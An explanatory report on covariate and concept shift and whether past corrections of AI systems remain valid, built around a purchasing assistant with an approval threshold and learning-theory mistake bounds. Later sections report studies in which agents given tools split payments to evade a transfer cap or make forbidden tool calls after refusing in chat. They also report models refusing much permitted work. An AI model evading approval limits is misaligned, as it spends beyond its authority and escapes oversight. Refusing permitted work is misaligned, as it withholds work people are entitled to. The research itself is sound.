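# Covariate Shift, Concept Shift and Whether Past Corrections of AI Systems Still Apply

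## What do covariate shift and concept shift mean for an AI system's behaviour?

In statistics and machine learning, covariate shift and concept shift are two ways the world can move away from the examples a system learned from. Under covariate shift, the system meets a different mix of cases, but the right answer to each case stays the same. Under concept shift, the right answer changes for at least some cases. Researchers developed the distinction for classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as emails or X-rays into categories. It also applies to AI systems that act on people's behalf, since these can start to fail for either reason.

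Suppose a company lets an AI assistant buy its supplies but requires it to ask a manager before any purchase of $500 or more. The assistant orders a $620 office chair without asking, and the manager tells it that it should have asked. It also asks about a $90 box of toner, and the manager tells it to buy such things without asking. The company keeps these corrections on file, along with many later ones. If the company then gives the assistant a new tool for signing supplier contracts but leaves the approval rule unchanged, that is covariate shift. If it instead raises the threshold to $800, that is concept shift. After either change, the company needs to know which of the old corrections still apply.

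### Two factors of one distribution

X is the situation and Y is the correct behaviour in it. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every pairing of X and Y. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 requests a month, of which 700 are for less than $500, 200 are for $500 up to $800, and 100 are for $800 or more. Under the $500 rule, the pairing "less than $500, buy" has probability 0.7, "$500 up to $800, ask" has 0.2, and "$800 or more, ask" has 0.1. Every other pairing has probability zero.

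A joint distribution of this sort splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) is the mix of situations, here 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. P(Y|X) is the probability that a given behaviour is the correct one in a given situation. In the example it is always 0 or 1, because the rule determines the correct behaviour in every case. It would lie in between if the available information weren't enough to determine the correct behaviour. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X).

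When the threshold rises to $800, the probability that asking is correct for a $620 purchase drops from 1 to 0, even if the mix of requests stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) treats this kind of moved threshold as concept shift that also changes how common each label is. In the example, the share of requests that call for approval falls from 30% to 10%. Label shift, by contrast, is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed, and it suits problems such as diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms.

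### Where the terms come from

In statistics, a covariate is an input variable. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000 for cases where the inputs used to evaluate a model's predictions follow a different distribution from the inputs in the observed data. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues compared his definition with six others in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012) and found that they were inconsistent. One defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an output given the input, although the term usually means that P(Y|X) stays the same while the distribution of inputs changes.

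Their proposal has become the standard taxonomy. It uses "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use, with covariate shift, prior probability shift (label shift) and concept shift as the main types. They reserved covariate shift for problems in which the input determines the label, such as the purchasing rule, where the price determines whether the assistant must ask. They also renamed "concept drift" to "concept shift" for consistency, and required P(X) to stay fixed in it.

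That last condition left out the case in which P(X) and P(Y|X) change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought this case rarer than the others, and too hard to solve at the time. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, saw no reason to think it rare, and they count it as concept shift. Their wider definition seems better for AI systems that work under human rules. Once the company raises its threshold, staff will probably put through more $700 orders, because they no longer need a signature. It would be odd if that side effect stopped the change from counting as concept shift. A change in the target is therefore enough for concept shift, whether or not the mix of situations also changes.

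The older term "concept drift" is still in use, but its meaning varies. Researchers who study data streams commonly use it for any change in the distribution, as Souza and colleagues note. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) still does so, calling a change in P(X) "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y|X) "real drift". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, treats "concept drift" as a synonym of concept shift. According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), some authors instead use "concept shift" for sudden changes and "concept drift" for slow ones, regardless of what changes. Unless the definition is known, a statement that a deployed model "suffered from concept drift" may mean that the correct answers changed or only that the inputs did.

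Concept shift is harder to define for situations that occur only before or only after the change, because P(Y|X) has no definite value for a situation that never occurs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of change in P(Y|X) is ill-defined when the two sets of situations do not match, and offers a replacement. Correct behaviours can be compared directly in the situations that occur both before and after the change, which are called the overlap or shared support. Before the new tool arrived, the assistant had never handled a supplier contract, so its records could not show what was correct for one. But the company's rule covers all purchases, so it fixed the correct behaviour for contracts before anyone asked the assistant to sign one. Where the existing norms do not clearly cover the new situations, people can describe the same change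 as either covariate shift or concept shift.

### From classifiers to systems that act

Four terms carry the distinction over from classifiers to AI systems.

For an AI system's behaviour, the *situation* takes the place of the input. For a language model that only answers questions, the input is text, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives unfamiliar vocabulary, styles and structures as typical covariate shifts, such as a medical abbreviation that is new to the model or code in the middle of a prompt. For a system that acts, the situation includes the request, its tools, its permissions and the state of the task. The request "get us printer paper for the year" can therefore be part of a new situation even if the words are the same as last year's, because the assistant can now sign a twelve-month contract, when before it could only order from a web shop.

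The *target* takes the place of P(Y|X). It is the function that gives the correct behaviour for each situation under the norms in force, whether those norms come from a company policy, a statute or the developer's own guidelines. A *norm revision* is a decision by a developer, a lawmaker or a society that changes what counts as correct. The classifier literature describes similar changes. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) describes a system that predicts whether flu patients will recover or develop complications, when the meaning of "complication" widens to include more conditions. Some of the correct labels change even though the patients do not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) attributes such changes to new knowledge that alters the definition of a label. The purchasing rule, by contrast,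 could change without anyone learning anything new about chairs or toner, because the company decided to allow more.

The *learned rule* is what the system actually does across situations, as opposed to what it should do. It can seldom be stated in a sentence. In a language model, it results from billions of numerical weights and the software around them, and it extends to situations the model has not yet met, because the model will do something in those too. The rule can also involve chance, so strictly it gives a probability for each possible behaviour. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023. They also put the same questions twice to the same version and got different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

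A *correction* is a recorded pair (x, y), such as "$620 chair, ask first", in which somebody told the system the correct behaviour y for a situation x. It is *valid* as long as the target still gives y for x, whether or not the system follows it. Corrections also appear in learning theory, where mistake bounds limit the total number of errors a learner can make, whatever the order of the cases.

### Three things that can change

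Kouw and Loog write a classifier's error as the probability that its output differs from the correct label. With a target f and a learned rule h in place of labels and classifier, the same quantity is

error = Σ P(x) · [h(x) ≠ f(x)]

The sum runs over all situations x, and the bracket equals 1 where the learned rule differs from the target and 0 elsewhere. The error depends on the mix of situations P(x), the target f and the learned rule h. A change in any one of these can raise the error, even if the other two stay the same. For example, suppose the assistant, which gets 1,000 requests a month, starts with a learned rule that matches the company's on every ordinary purchase, but would sign a contract without asking if it ever got the chance.

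| What happens | Requests per month | Target | Learned rule | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 700 below $500, 200 from $500 up to $800, 100 from $800 | Ask from $500 | Asks from $500; would sign contracts unasked | 0 |
| Contract tool arrives (covariate shift) | 600 below $500 (100 fewer than before), still 200 from $500 up to $800 and 100 from $800, plus 100 supplier contracts, each worth more than $500 | Unchanged | Unchanged | 100 contracts signed without approval |
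| Threshold rises (concept shift) | Unchanged | Ask from $800 | Unchanged | 200 needless requests for approval |
| Provider updates the model (neither shift) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Asks only from $800 | 200 purchases without approval |

The assistant's fault with the contract tool was in the learned rule all along. It caused no errors while contracts never came up, but it did once the mix of situations changed to include them. Under the higher threshold, the assistant still does exactly what it did the month before, but that behaviour is now wrong.

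The model update is neither covariate shift nor concept shift, because the requests and the company's rule are the same and the system itself has changed. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) makes a similar distinction for systems that keep learning. It separates real concept drift from "criterion drift", which comes from the algorithm's own choices. According to the paper, the two affect the learning process in the same way. That may be true for the learner, but someone deciding what to do with a file of corrections still needs to distinguish the causes.

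Changes of this third sort are common with commercial models, because the companies that run them can alter them after release. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes providers that update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure behind an unchanged access point, so requests from a customer's application that used to go through may suddenly be refused. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on offer is the one in the safety documentation. From May 2024, for instance, DeepSeek served several successive versions of its model under the name "deepseek-chat". *Silent Updates* lists changes to a system's tools as silent changes, along with changes to weights, classifiers and routing between models. This report treats a new tool as a change in the situation instead, even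 if the provider adds it without telling anyone.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a learned rule can change while the system's name stays the same. In this audit, a second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in long conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers graded how far ChatGPT encouraged those ideas or pushed back. When they tested the same ChatGPT-5 access point two months later, the behaviour had reversed, although nobody had redefined what a good reply to a delusional user is. The access point's name ends in "latest", and OpenAI can switch it to a newer version at any time, so an update is the natural explanation, though outsiders cannot confirm it.

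A system's learned rule can also change while its weights stay the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured how their behaviour changed on unrelated questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests. One of the two reasons step by step before it answers. With that reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share passed three-quarters, and the damage showed only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. Kaplan induced the drift on purpose and in small models, so the figures are weak evidence about commercial systems. But operators do turn reasoning down to save time and money, and doing so can cause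 this kind of change.

One can measure such a change directly. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, defines behavioural drift between two versions as the probability that they choose different outcomes for the same request:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, abstaining or passing the matter to a human. After the purchasing assistant's faulty update, D is 0.2 because the assistant now treats 200 of the 1,000 requests differently. If the company had instead raised its threshold to $800 and retrained the assistant to match, D would also be 0.2, over the same 200 requests, but every change would be correct. *RADE* warns that a value above zero is not a failure in itself. The formula compares one learned rule with another and does not include the target.

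The manager's note about the $620 chair is still valid after the faulty update, but the assistant has stopped following it. When the company instead raises the threshold, the note is out of date, even if the assistant follows it exactly.

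## How does each kind of shift affect past corrections?

Covariate shift leaves the target alone, so it voids no corrections, however unfamiliar the new situations are. Concept shift voids a correction if the old and new targets differ in its situation:

(x, y) becomes void if f_old(x) ≠ f_new(x)

All other corrections stay valid.

A valid correction may be of little use. A company could hold 10,000 valid corrections about toner and chairs and have none that help with a supplier contract. Learning theorists measure how useful a set of corrections is by counting the mistakes a learner could still make after using all of them.

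### The halving algorithm

In online learning, a learner meets cases one at a time. It answers each case and then finds out whether the answer was correct. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, assumed that one fixed target gives the correct answer to every case, and worked out how many mistakes a learner could make in total. The simplest method he describes is the halving algorithm. It starts from a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is the target, and repeats two steps:

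1. For each new case, check what every rule on the list would do, and do what most of them would do.
2. When the correct answer arrives, strike off every rule that would have given a different one.

Suppose the list starts with N rules. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the rules on the list would have made it too, because the learner followed the majority. Step 2 strikes them all off, so after m mistakes at most N/2^m rules remain. The target itself always gives the correct answer, so it never leaves the list, and N/2^m can't fall below 1. Therefore

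m ≤ log₂ N

The proof does not depend on which cases arrive, how often, or in what order, and Littlestone points out that an adversary could choose the cases. Covariate shift, a change in P(X), therefore cannot raise the limit on the total number of mistakes.

Littlestone proved this for two possible answers, such as "buy" and "ask". It also holds for more than two if each correction gives the correct behaviour. When the learner errs, at least as many rules gave its answer as gave the correct one, so at most half of the rules on the list gave the correct answer. If the manager only said "wrong", the limit would be weaker.

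The same limit holds if the learner updates its list only after mistakes. A company that records a correction only when its assistant makes a mistake therefore has the same worst case as one that records every decision.

Suppose the purchasing assistant learns its approval rule in this way, and prices are in whole dollars. The 1,024 candidate rules are "ask for approval at $1 or more", "ask for approval at $2 or more" and so on up to $1,024. Since log₂ 1,024 = 10, the assistant makes at most 10 mistakes, whatever it has to buy. Doubling the number of candidates would raise the limit to 11.

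No learner can guarantee fewer than 10 mistakes with this list, because an opponent who picks the purchases can wait to settle on a threshold. The opponent starts with a $512 purchase, for which half the rules would ask and half would buy. Whatever the learner does, the opponent declares it wrong, which leaves 512 rules. The opponent then picks the middle price among those and repeats the process, forcing ten mistakes before only one rule is left.

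Other lists of the same length are much easier to learn. Suppose the company bars exactly one of its 1,024 suppliers, and the learner has to find out which. There are again 1,024 candidate rules, but the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake, because it orders from everyone until it orders from the barred supplier, and that correction identifies the rule. Littlestone gives an example of this form to show that log₂ N can be far above the actual worst-case number of mistakes.

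### Mistakes that arrive late

Suppose the company's threshold is $500 and every purchase in the first year costs $255 or less. For a $255 purchase, the rules from "ask from $1" to "ask from $255" would ask, and the other 769 would buy. The learner buys, which is correct. For cheaper purchases, the majority for buying is at least as large, so the learner makes no mistakes that year.

The year's corrections have ruled out every threshold up to $255, which leaves 769 candidates. Since log₂ 769 is about 9.6, the learner can still make up to 9 mistakes once the company starts making larger purchases. When the candidates are evenly split, the learner asks. The following order of purchases causes all 9 mistakes.

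| Purchase | Rules that would ask | Rules that would buy | Learner | Correct | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $639 | 384 | 385 | Buys | Ask | 384 |
| $447 | 192 | 192 | Asks | Buy | 192 |
| $542 | 95 | 97 | Buys | Ask | 95 |
| $495 | 48 | 47 | Asks | Buy | 47 |
| $518 | 23 | 24 | Buys | Ask | 23 |
| $506 | 11 | 12 | Buys | Ask | 11 |
| $500 | 5 | 6 | Buys | Ask | 5 |
| $498 | 3 | 2 | Asks | Buy | 2 |
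| $499 | 1 | 1 | Asks | Buy | 1 |

Only "ask from $500" is left, and the learner makes no more mistakes while the company keeps that rule. This is a worst case, and an ordinary run of purchases would probably cause fewer mistakes. But a year without mistakes lowered the limit only from 10 to 9. If the learner had updated its list only after mistakes, the limit would have stayed at 10.

Littlestone says that a limit on the total number of mistakes does not determine when they will happen. The learner could see the same case any number of times before it meets one it can't yet handle. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how a system will behave when it meets a new mix of situations.

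The speed of the change matters too. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* covers a fixed target with correct labels and a slowly changing mix of cases. If the mix changes between one case and the next by no more than an amount of order ε²/(d log(1/ε)), then any learner whose rule fits all past cases keeps its error rate within ε. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the list of rules is. It is the largest number of cases to which the rules can give every possible combination of answers. For price thresholds d is 1, because no threshold would make the assistant ask about the cheaper of two purchases and buy the more expensive one without asking. If the assistant's purchases grew slowly enough, it would be corrected on slightly larger purchases before it faced much larger ones. In the table, however, its purchases jump from $255 to $639.

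Whether old corrections apply to new kinds of purchases also depends on the candidate rules. In the previous section, the assistant gained a tool for signing supplier contracts. If every candidate applies one threshold to all purchases, corrections on web orders also determine the threshold for contracts. If the list instead allows one threshold for web orders and another for contracts, there are 1,024 × 1,024 pairs of thresholds, and the limit is 20 mistakes. Corrections on web orders could identify the first threshold exactly and still leave 1,024 candidates for the second. Even though all the old corrections are valid, the assistant could then make up to 10 mistakes after it gets the contract tool, even if that happens ten years later.

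### When the threshold rises

After the nine mistakes in the table, the learner has one rule left, "ask from $500". The company now raises its threshold to $800. The old and new rules agree on purchases below $500 and at $800 or more, so the learner still answers those correctly. Then someone orders a $620 chair. The learner asks, the manager tells it to buy, and it eliminates its last rule.

The list is now empty. The proof assumed that the target would never leave the list, but "ask from $800" left it at the first mistake, when the manager said that the $639 purchase needed approval. That correction was right at the time. If the learner starts again with all 1,024 rules, it can make up to 10 more mistakes.

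If the company had raised the threshold from $500 to $800 at the end of the first year, all past corrections would still have applied, because none concerned a purchase between $500 and $799. "Ask from $800" was still among the 769 candidates, and the limit would have stayed at 9.

By the time of the $620 chair, the table's corrections on purchases of $500, $506, $518, $542 and $639 are void. The other four are still valid, and so are all the corrections from the first year. If a file held 1,000 corrections in the same proportions as the monthly requests in the previous section, 200 would be void and 800 valid.

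For a single threshold, keeping the valid corrections lowers the maximum number of mistakes only from 10 to 9, because they rule out thresholds below $500 and leave 525 candidates. The benefit is much larger when the norms cover many separate matters. Suppose the company has 50 thresholds, one for each kind of purchase, with 1,024 candidates for each. Learning them all from scratch takes up to 500 mistakes. If the company then revises one threshold, the learner makes at most 10 more mistakes if it discards only the corrections on that kind of purchase, but up to 500 if it discards all of them.

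A learner that has only the new corrections may find it hard to tell which old ones no longer apply. "Buy the $620 chair" contradicts the old instructions to ask at $500, $506, $518 and $542, but not the one to ask at $639. If the learner drops only the four contradicted corrections, its candidates are the 19 thresholds from $621 to $639, all of which are wrong. It would then make another mistake on a $700 purchase, and again no threshold would fit all the corrections it had kept. If the company announces the new threshold, the learner can tell which old corrections still apply without making any mistakes.

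### Repeated changes

If a company changes its threshold k times and announces the date of each change, a learner can restart after each one and make at most (k + 1) × 10 mistakes. If the company doesn't announce the changes, the learner also has to work out when they happened.

The halving proof also limits the number of mistakes when the learner doesn't know the date of a change. Each candidate rule is now a whole schedule, such as "ask from $500 until the 7,000th request, then from $800". With 12,000 requests in a year, a single change could come at any of 11,999 points, and there are at most 1,024 × 1,024 choices for the thresholds before and after it. A learner that applies the halving algorithm to this list of schedules makes at most 33 mistakes. If the date is announced, the limit is 20, so not knowing it raises the limit by 13. With four changes in the year, the limit is 99 if the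 dates are unknown and 50 if they are announced.

This method isn't practical, because even one change gives more than 12 billion schedules. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) gives a similar guarantee while storing only one weight for each candidate rule. In the version called Fixed Share, the learner lowers the weight of each rule that errs, then takes a small part of the total weight and spreads it evenly over all the rules. "Ask from $800" has a low weight while the threshold is $500, but the sharing keeps it high enough to recover within a few cases once the threshold rises.

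Herbster and Warmuth compare their learner with the best possible schedule of rules, chosen in hindsight. For n rules, k changes and ℓ cases, the learner's extra loss is at most of the order of

k log n + k log(ℓ/k)

The k log n term is the extra loss from finding the new rule after each change, and k log(ℓ/k) is the extra loss from finding out when the changes happened. A variant for losses of at most one per case replaces ℓ with the loss of the best schedule, so the extra loss does not grow with the length of the record. No rule has to be perfect, because the comparison is with the best schedule.

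Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, describe an earlier method that kept every rule's weight above a minimum, and they note that k changes in the target raise its mistake limit by about a factor of k. In all of these results, the mistake limit keeps rising as the target changes, whereas a fixed target has one limit for all time.

### Gradual drift and the best memory

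Norms can also change gradually. Managers might let the assistant buy slightly more expensive items each week without anyone announcing a new policy. Helmbold and Long introduce this problem with Rip van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years and wakes up out of touch, and they ask how long someone can nap before that happens.

In Helmbold and Long's model, cases arrive at random from a fixed mix. Between one case and the next, the target may change in situations that make up at most a share Δ of that mix. Their learner keeps only the most recent cases and uses the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. They proved that it can keep its error rate below ε if Δ is at most a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)). Long (1999), in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*, removed the logarithm from this bound with a more complicated method.

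Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, restate these results as error rates. For a constant drift rate, the simpler method of using recent cases has an error of order

√(d · Δ · log(1/Δ))

With d = 1 and Δ = 0.0001, the error is about 3%, ignoring constant factors. At that rate of drift, a threshold could move from $500 to $800 in 2,000 requests, or two months, if a fifth of all requests fall in that range. Halving the error requires drift to be roughly four times slower.

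The square root comes from a trade-off in how many cases to keep. If the learner keeps the last m cases, the target has moved since the older ones, which adds an error of about Δ(m + 1)/2. Keeping fewer cases reduces this error but makes similar rules harder to tell apart, which adds about d ln(m/d)/m. For d = 1 and Δ = 0.0001, the two errors add up as follows.

| Cases kept | Error from outdated cases | Error from too few cases | Total |
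|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| 300 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| 3,000 | 15.0% | 0.3% | 15.3% |

The learner does best here with a memory of about 300 cases, or nine days of requests. Keeping more than that increases its error. If the target is fixed, Δ is zero, the error from outdated cases disappears, and the learner does best to keep everything. Past corrections are therefore worth keeping indefinitely under covariate shift, but under steady concept shift they eventually stop being useful.

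These percentages show how the error grows with the drift rate, but a real assistant's error rate could be quite different. They leave out constants, which run to the hundreds in Hanneke and colleagues' proof. No learner can avoid such errors entirely. Helmbold and Long proved for several classes of rules that no algorithm, even with unlimited computing power, can tolerate drift faster than a constant times ε²/d. An assistant that errs on 3% of 1,000 monthly requests makes 30 mistakes every month while the drift continues, compared with at most 10 in its lifetime under a fixed threshold.

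The same trade-off applies to a sudden change. When the threshold jumps from $500 to $800, the old record is wrong for 20% of requests. A learner with only a few new cases still does better with the old record than with those cases alone. If we ignore constants, the formula favours the old record until about 13 new cases have arrived.

In practice, the learner doesn't know how fast the norms are drifting, so Hanneke and colleagues let it choose how many past cases to use. It looks back as far as it can while a single rule still fits nearly all the cases, then uses the rule that fits them best. They proved that this gives roughly the same error as knowing the drift rate in advance, even when the rate varies over time. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) covers the case where the mix of situations and the target both change slowly. Its algorithm's error is within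 a logarithmic factor of the best achievable.

### New situations without labels

A learner that must answer every case will sometimes guess, and may learn the correct answer only by getting it wrong. It could avoid some of these mistakes by declining to answer. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) worked out when this is possible. Their learner has old cases with labels and a batch of new cases without them. The new cases can come from any distribution or be chosen by an adversary. Their main algorithm, Rejectron, first picks a rule that fits the old cases. It then searches for another rule that agrees with the first on the old cases but differs from it on many of the new ones. It abstains wherever the two differ, and repeats the search until it finds no more such rules.

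Suppose the assistant has seen only purchases up to $255, then gets a batch of requests for $300 to $900. Say it first picks the rule "ask from $640". The rule "ask from $256" fits the old cases equally well but gives a different answer for every purchase from $256 to $639. "Ask from $1,024" also fits them, but gives a different answer from $640 to $1,023. If enough of the new requests fall in these ranges, the assistant abstains on them and passes them to a manager. From $1,024 upwards, all the remaining rules require it to ask.

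Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with enough cases, this kind of learner makes few errors on the new cases and rarely abstains on cases like the old ones. With n old and n new cases, both rates are of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithms. They also proved a limit on how often it abstains in the new mix:

abstentions in the new mix ≤ abstentions in the old mix + distance between the mixes

The distance is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each kind of case. In the previous section's example, when the contract tool was added, contracts went from none to 10% of requests, and purchases under $500 fell from 70% to 60%. The distance is therefore 0.1, and the assistant would abstain on little more than a tenth of its requests. If the old and new mixes have no cases in common, the distance is 1, and the learner may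 have to abstain on everything.

The learner needs to see the new cases, but not their labels. If it can't see these cases, abstaining wherever the old corrections don't settle the answer can mean abstaining on every case, even if the mix hasn't changed, as Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*.

For example, if the assistant has never ordered from a supplier, it can't determine from old corrections whether that supplier is the barred one. A cautious assistant would therefore refer every order from an unfamiliar supplier to a manager. But if it can see next month's orders in advance, and they go to 300 unfamiliar suppliers, one order each, it can place them all, because at most one goes to the barred supplier. If 200 orders go to the same unfamiliar supplier, it should abstain on those, since all 200 could be wrong. Goldwasser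 and colleagues make the same argument for intervals on a line.

Abstaining also has a cost, because managers' time is limited. Kalai and Kanade count an error as a loss of 1 and an abstention as a smaller loss, α. Their learner considers every rule that fits the old labels, and chooses where to abstain so that its loss would be as small as possible under the worst of them. Its expected loss per case is at most

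α × distance between the mixes + 2d log₂(3n)/n

Suppose that asking a manager counts as a twentieth of an error, the distance is 0.1, and there are 10,000 old requests and 10,000 new ones. With d = 1, the loss is at most about 0.8% per request, of which 0.5% comes from asking a manager and 0.3% from uncertainty due to the finite record.

According to *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024), earlier methods of this kind relied on subroutines that are computationally hard even for simple rules. Another family of methods runs fast but may reject a whole batch because of a tiny shift. The paper gives efficient algorithms for rules such as linear separators and decision trees, assuming that the old cases follow a standard distribution such as a Gaussian. None of these results extends to a large language model.

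Abstaining doesn't help with concept shift. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the target stays the same, and note that it may change if the law changes. When the company raises its threshold to $800 and the requests stay the same, the distance between the old and new mixes of requests is zero. The $620 chair looks familiar, so the learner applies the old corrections and confidently gives the wrong answer.

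### What the limits assume

The halving proof requires the true rule to be on the list. Suppose the company's policy is that the assistant must ask before spending $500 or more, except on toner, which it may buy at any price. No single threshold fits both "ask about the $620 chair" and "buy the $700 toner", so the list of thresholds would end up empty even though the company hadn't changed its policy. A longer list avoids this, but it raises the limit on mistakes, log₂ N, which is the number of bits needed to pick out one rule from N. If the candidates were all the policies that someone could write in 2,000 characters of 8 bits each, the limit would be 16,000 mistakes, which is too high to be useful. Herbster and Warmuth's approach doesn't need a perfect rule, but its guarantee is weak if even the best schedule of rules on the list makes many mistakes.

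The limit of 10 also holds only if the learner uses every correction. The halving algorithm never repeats a corrected mistake, because it removes every rule that would make it. A language model doesn't keep a list of rules, and training it on a correction may not stop it from making the same mistake again. A real system could therefore make many more mistakes under the same fixed threshold.

Someone must also notice each error and supply the correct answer. In the purchasing example, a needless request for approval always reaches a manager, but an unapproved purchase may go unnoticed until someone checks the accounts. Five of the nine mistakes in the table were unapproved purchases. If the learner treats silence as approval, one unnoticed error can mislead it permanently. After buying the $639 item without complaint, it would rule out every threshold up to $639, including the correct one.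 It could then make unapproved purchases between $500 and $639 indefinitely, because the limit on mistakes no longer applies. A wrong correction from a manager causes the same problem.

Finally, the count doesn't reflect how much harm each mistake does. With 1,024 thresholds, the assistant never buys anything for $1,024 or more without asking, so ten mistakes can lead to at most about $10,000 of unapproved spending, which most companies could absorb. But a contract tool might let the assistant commit the company to millions of dollars in a single mistake, and it would also introduce the unfamiliar situations in which late mistakes are most likely.

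## Does growing capability mostly produce new situations under unchanged norms?

The case for yes is that growing capability puts a system in new situations, but the most important norms are general enough to cover them already. People give a more capable system tools, longer tasks and more freedom to act without supervision. "Do not help with serious harm" applied to chatbots that could only give advice, and it also applies to agents that can use tools to take actions such as sending money. "Stay within your authority" requires the purchasing assistant to ask about a $5,000 supplier contract just as it must ask about a $620 chair.

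Greater skill changes the mix of situations even when the tools stay the same. A better assistant might realize it could split a $900 order into two $450 orders, each below the threshold. The company never had to correct a weaker assistant for this, because that assistant never thought of it.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers kept the norm fixed and varied the system's capability or training. These experiments can show that greater capability leads to errors even when the norm stays the same, but not how often norms change while capability grows. They are therefore stronger evidence that growing capability produces new situations than that it mostly does so under unchanged norms.

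### The same request with tools

Yu, Carroll and Bentley tested a rule much like the company's in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026). Their simulated bank capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting a payment to get around the limit. They gave the same requests and policy to Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, two models whose weights anyone can download. In one mode the model could only reply in text, and in the other it also had a tool that made transfers.

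In text, Llama never proposed anything that broke the policy. With the tool, it attempted or made a forbidden transfer in 63% of the baseline cases, and in 85% of the cases that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral's rates were 0% and 76%. In one case, the model was asked to transfer $2,000 as an internal correction. It refused and cited the limit when it didn't have the tool, but sent $1,000 twice when it did.

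Yu and colleagues claim that both models complied perfectly in text, but in their own results Mistral broke the policy in 2% to 18% of its text replies in three of the five categories. The comparison is also between what the models said in one mode and what they did in the other, since a model without tools can't make a forbidden transfer. Still, the limit was $1,000 in both modes, and the models behaved much worse when they had the tool.

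*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request came in a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. Twenty automatic checks flagged forbidden tool calls, such as placing an order without the required approval ticket. In chat, the five models refused between 44% and 76% of harmful requests. The researchers then counted how often each model made a forbidden call when a request it had refused in chat came with tools.

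| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to a forbidden call with tools | The same, with a safety reminder in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, but Qwen went on to make a forbidden tool call more than twice as often, so a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its behaviour with tools. Command R's figure is low only because it rarely called tools. It did so on 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls broke a rule.

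Gupta and colleagues also measured a pattern of activity inside the models that earlier research had linked to refusal. The pattern was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted a forbidden call. Restoring it to its chat level eliminated 13% to 34% of the forbidden calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the models made no call at all. Most of the calls they still made broke a rule. What the models had learned in chat affected whether they acted but did little to make their actions safer.

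The chat and tool versions of a request had the same intent but different wording, and the tool versions named particular tools, so some of the gap may come from the wording. That would matter to someone trying to fix the models, but it doesn't affect the classification. Wording and tools are both part of the situation, and the correct behaviour was the same in both versions.

### Too much caution in new situations

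A system can also fail by refusing things it should do. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, measured both kinds of failure. They rewrote each of a set of harmful agent tasks as a family of four tasks with the same topic, tools and type of workflow. One was ordinary permitted work, one was permitted but looked risky, one was forbidden but looked routine, and one was openly harmful. They ran 1,000 families on 17 configurations, made up of 14 models and three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it working).

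OpenAI's GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Claude Opus 4.8 blocked 99.9% and completed 40.4%. An "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2% of the permitted tasks but blocked only 66.4% of the forbidden actions. Larger models were generally better at blocking than the smallest ones, but varied widely in how much permitted work they completed.

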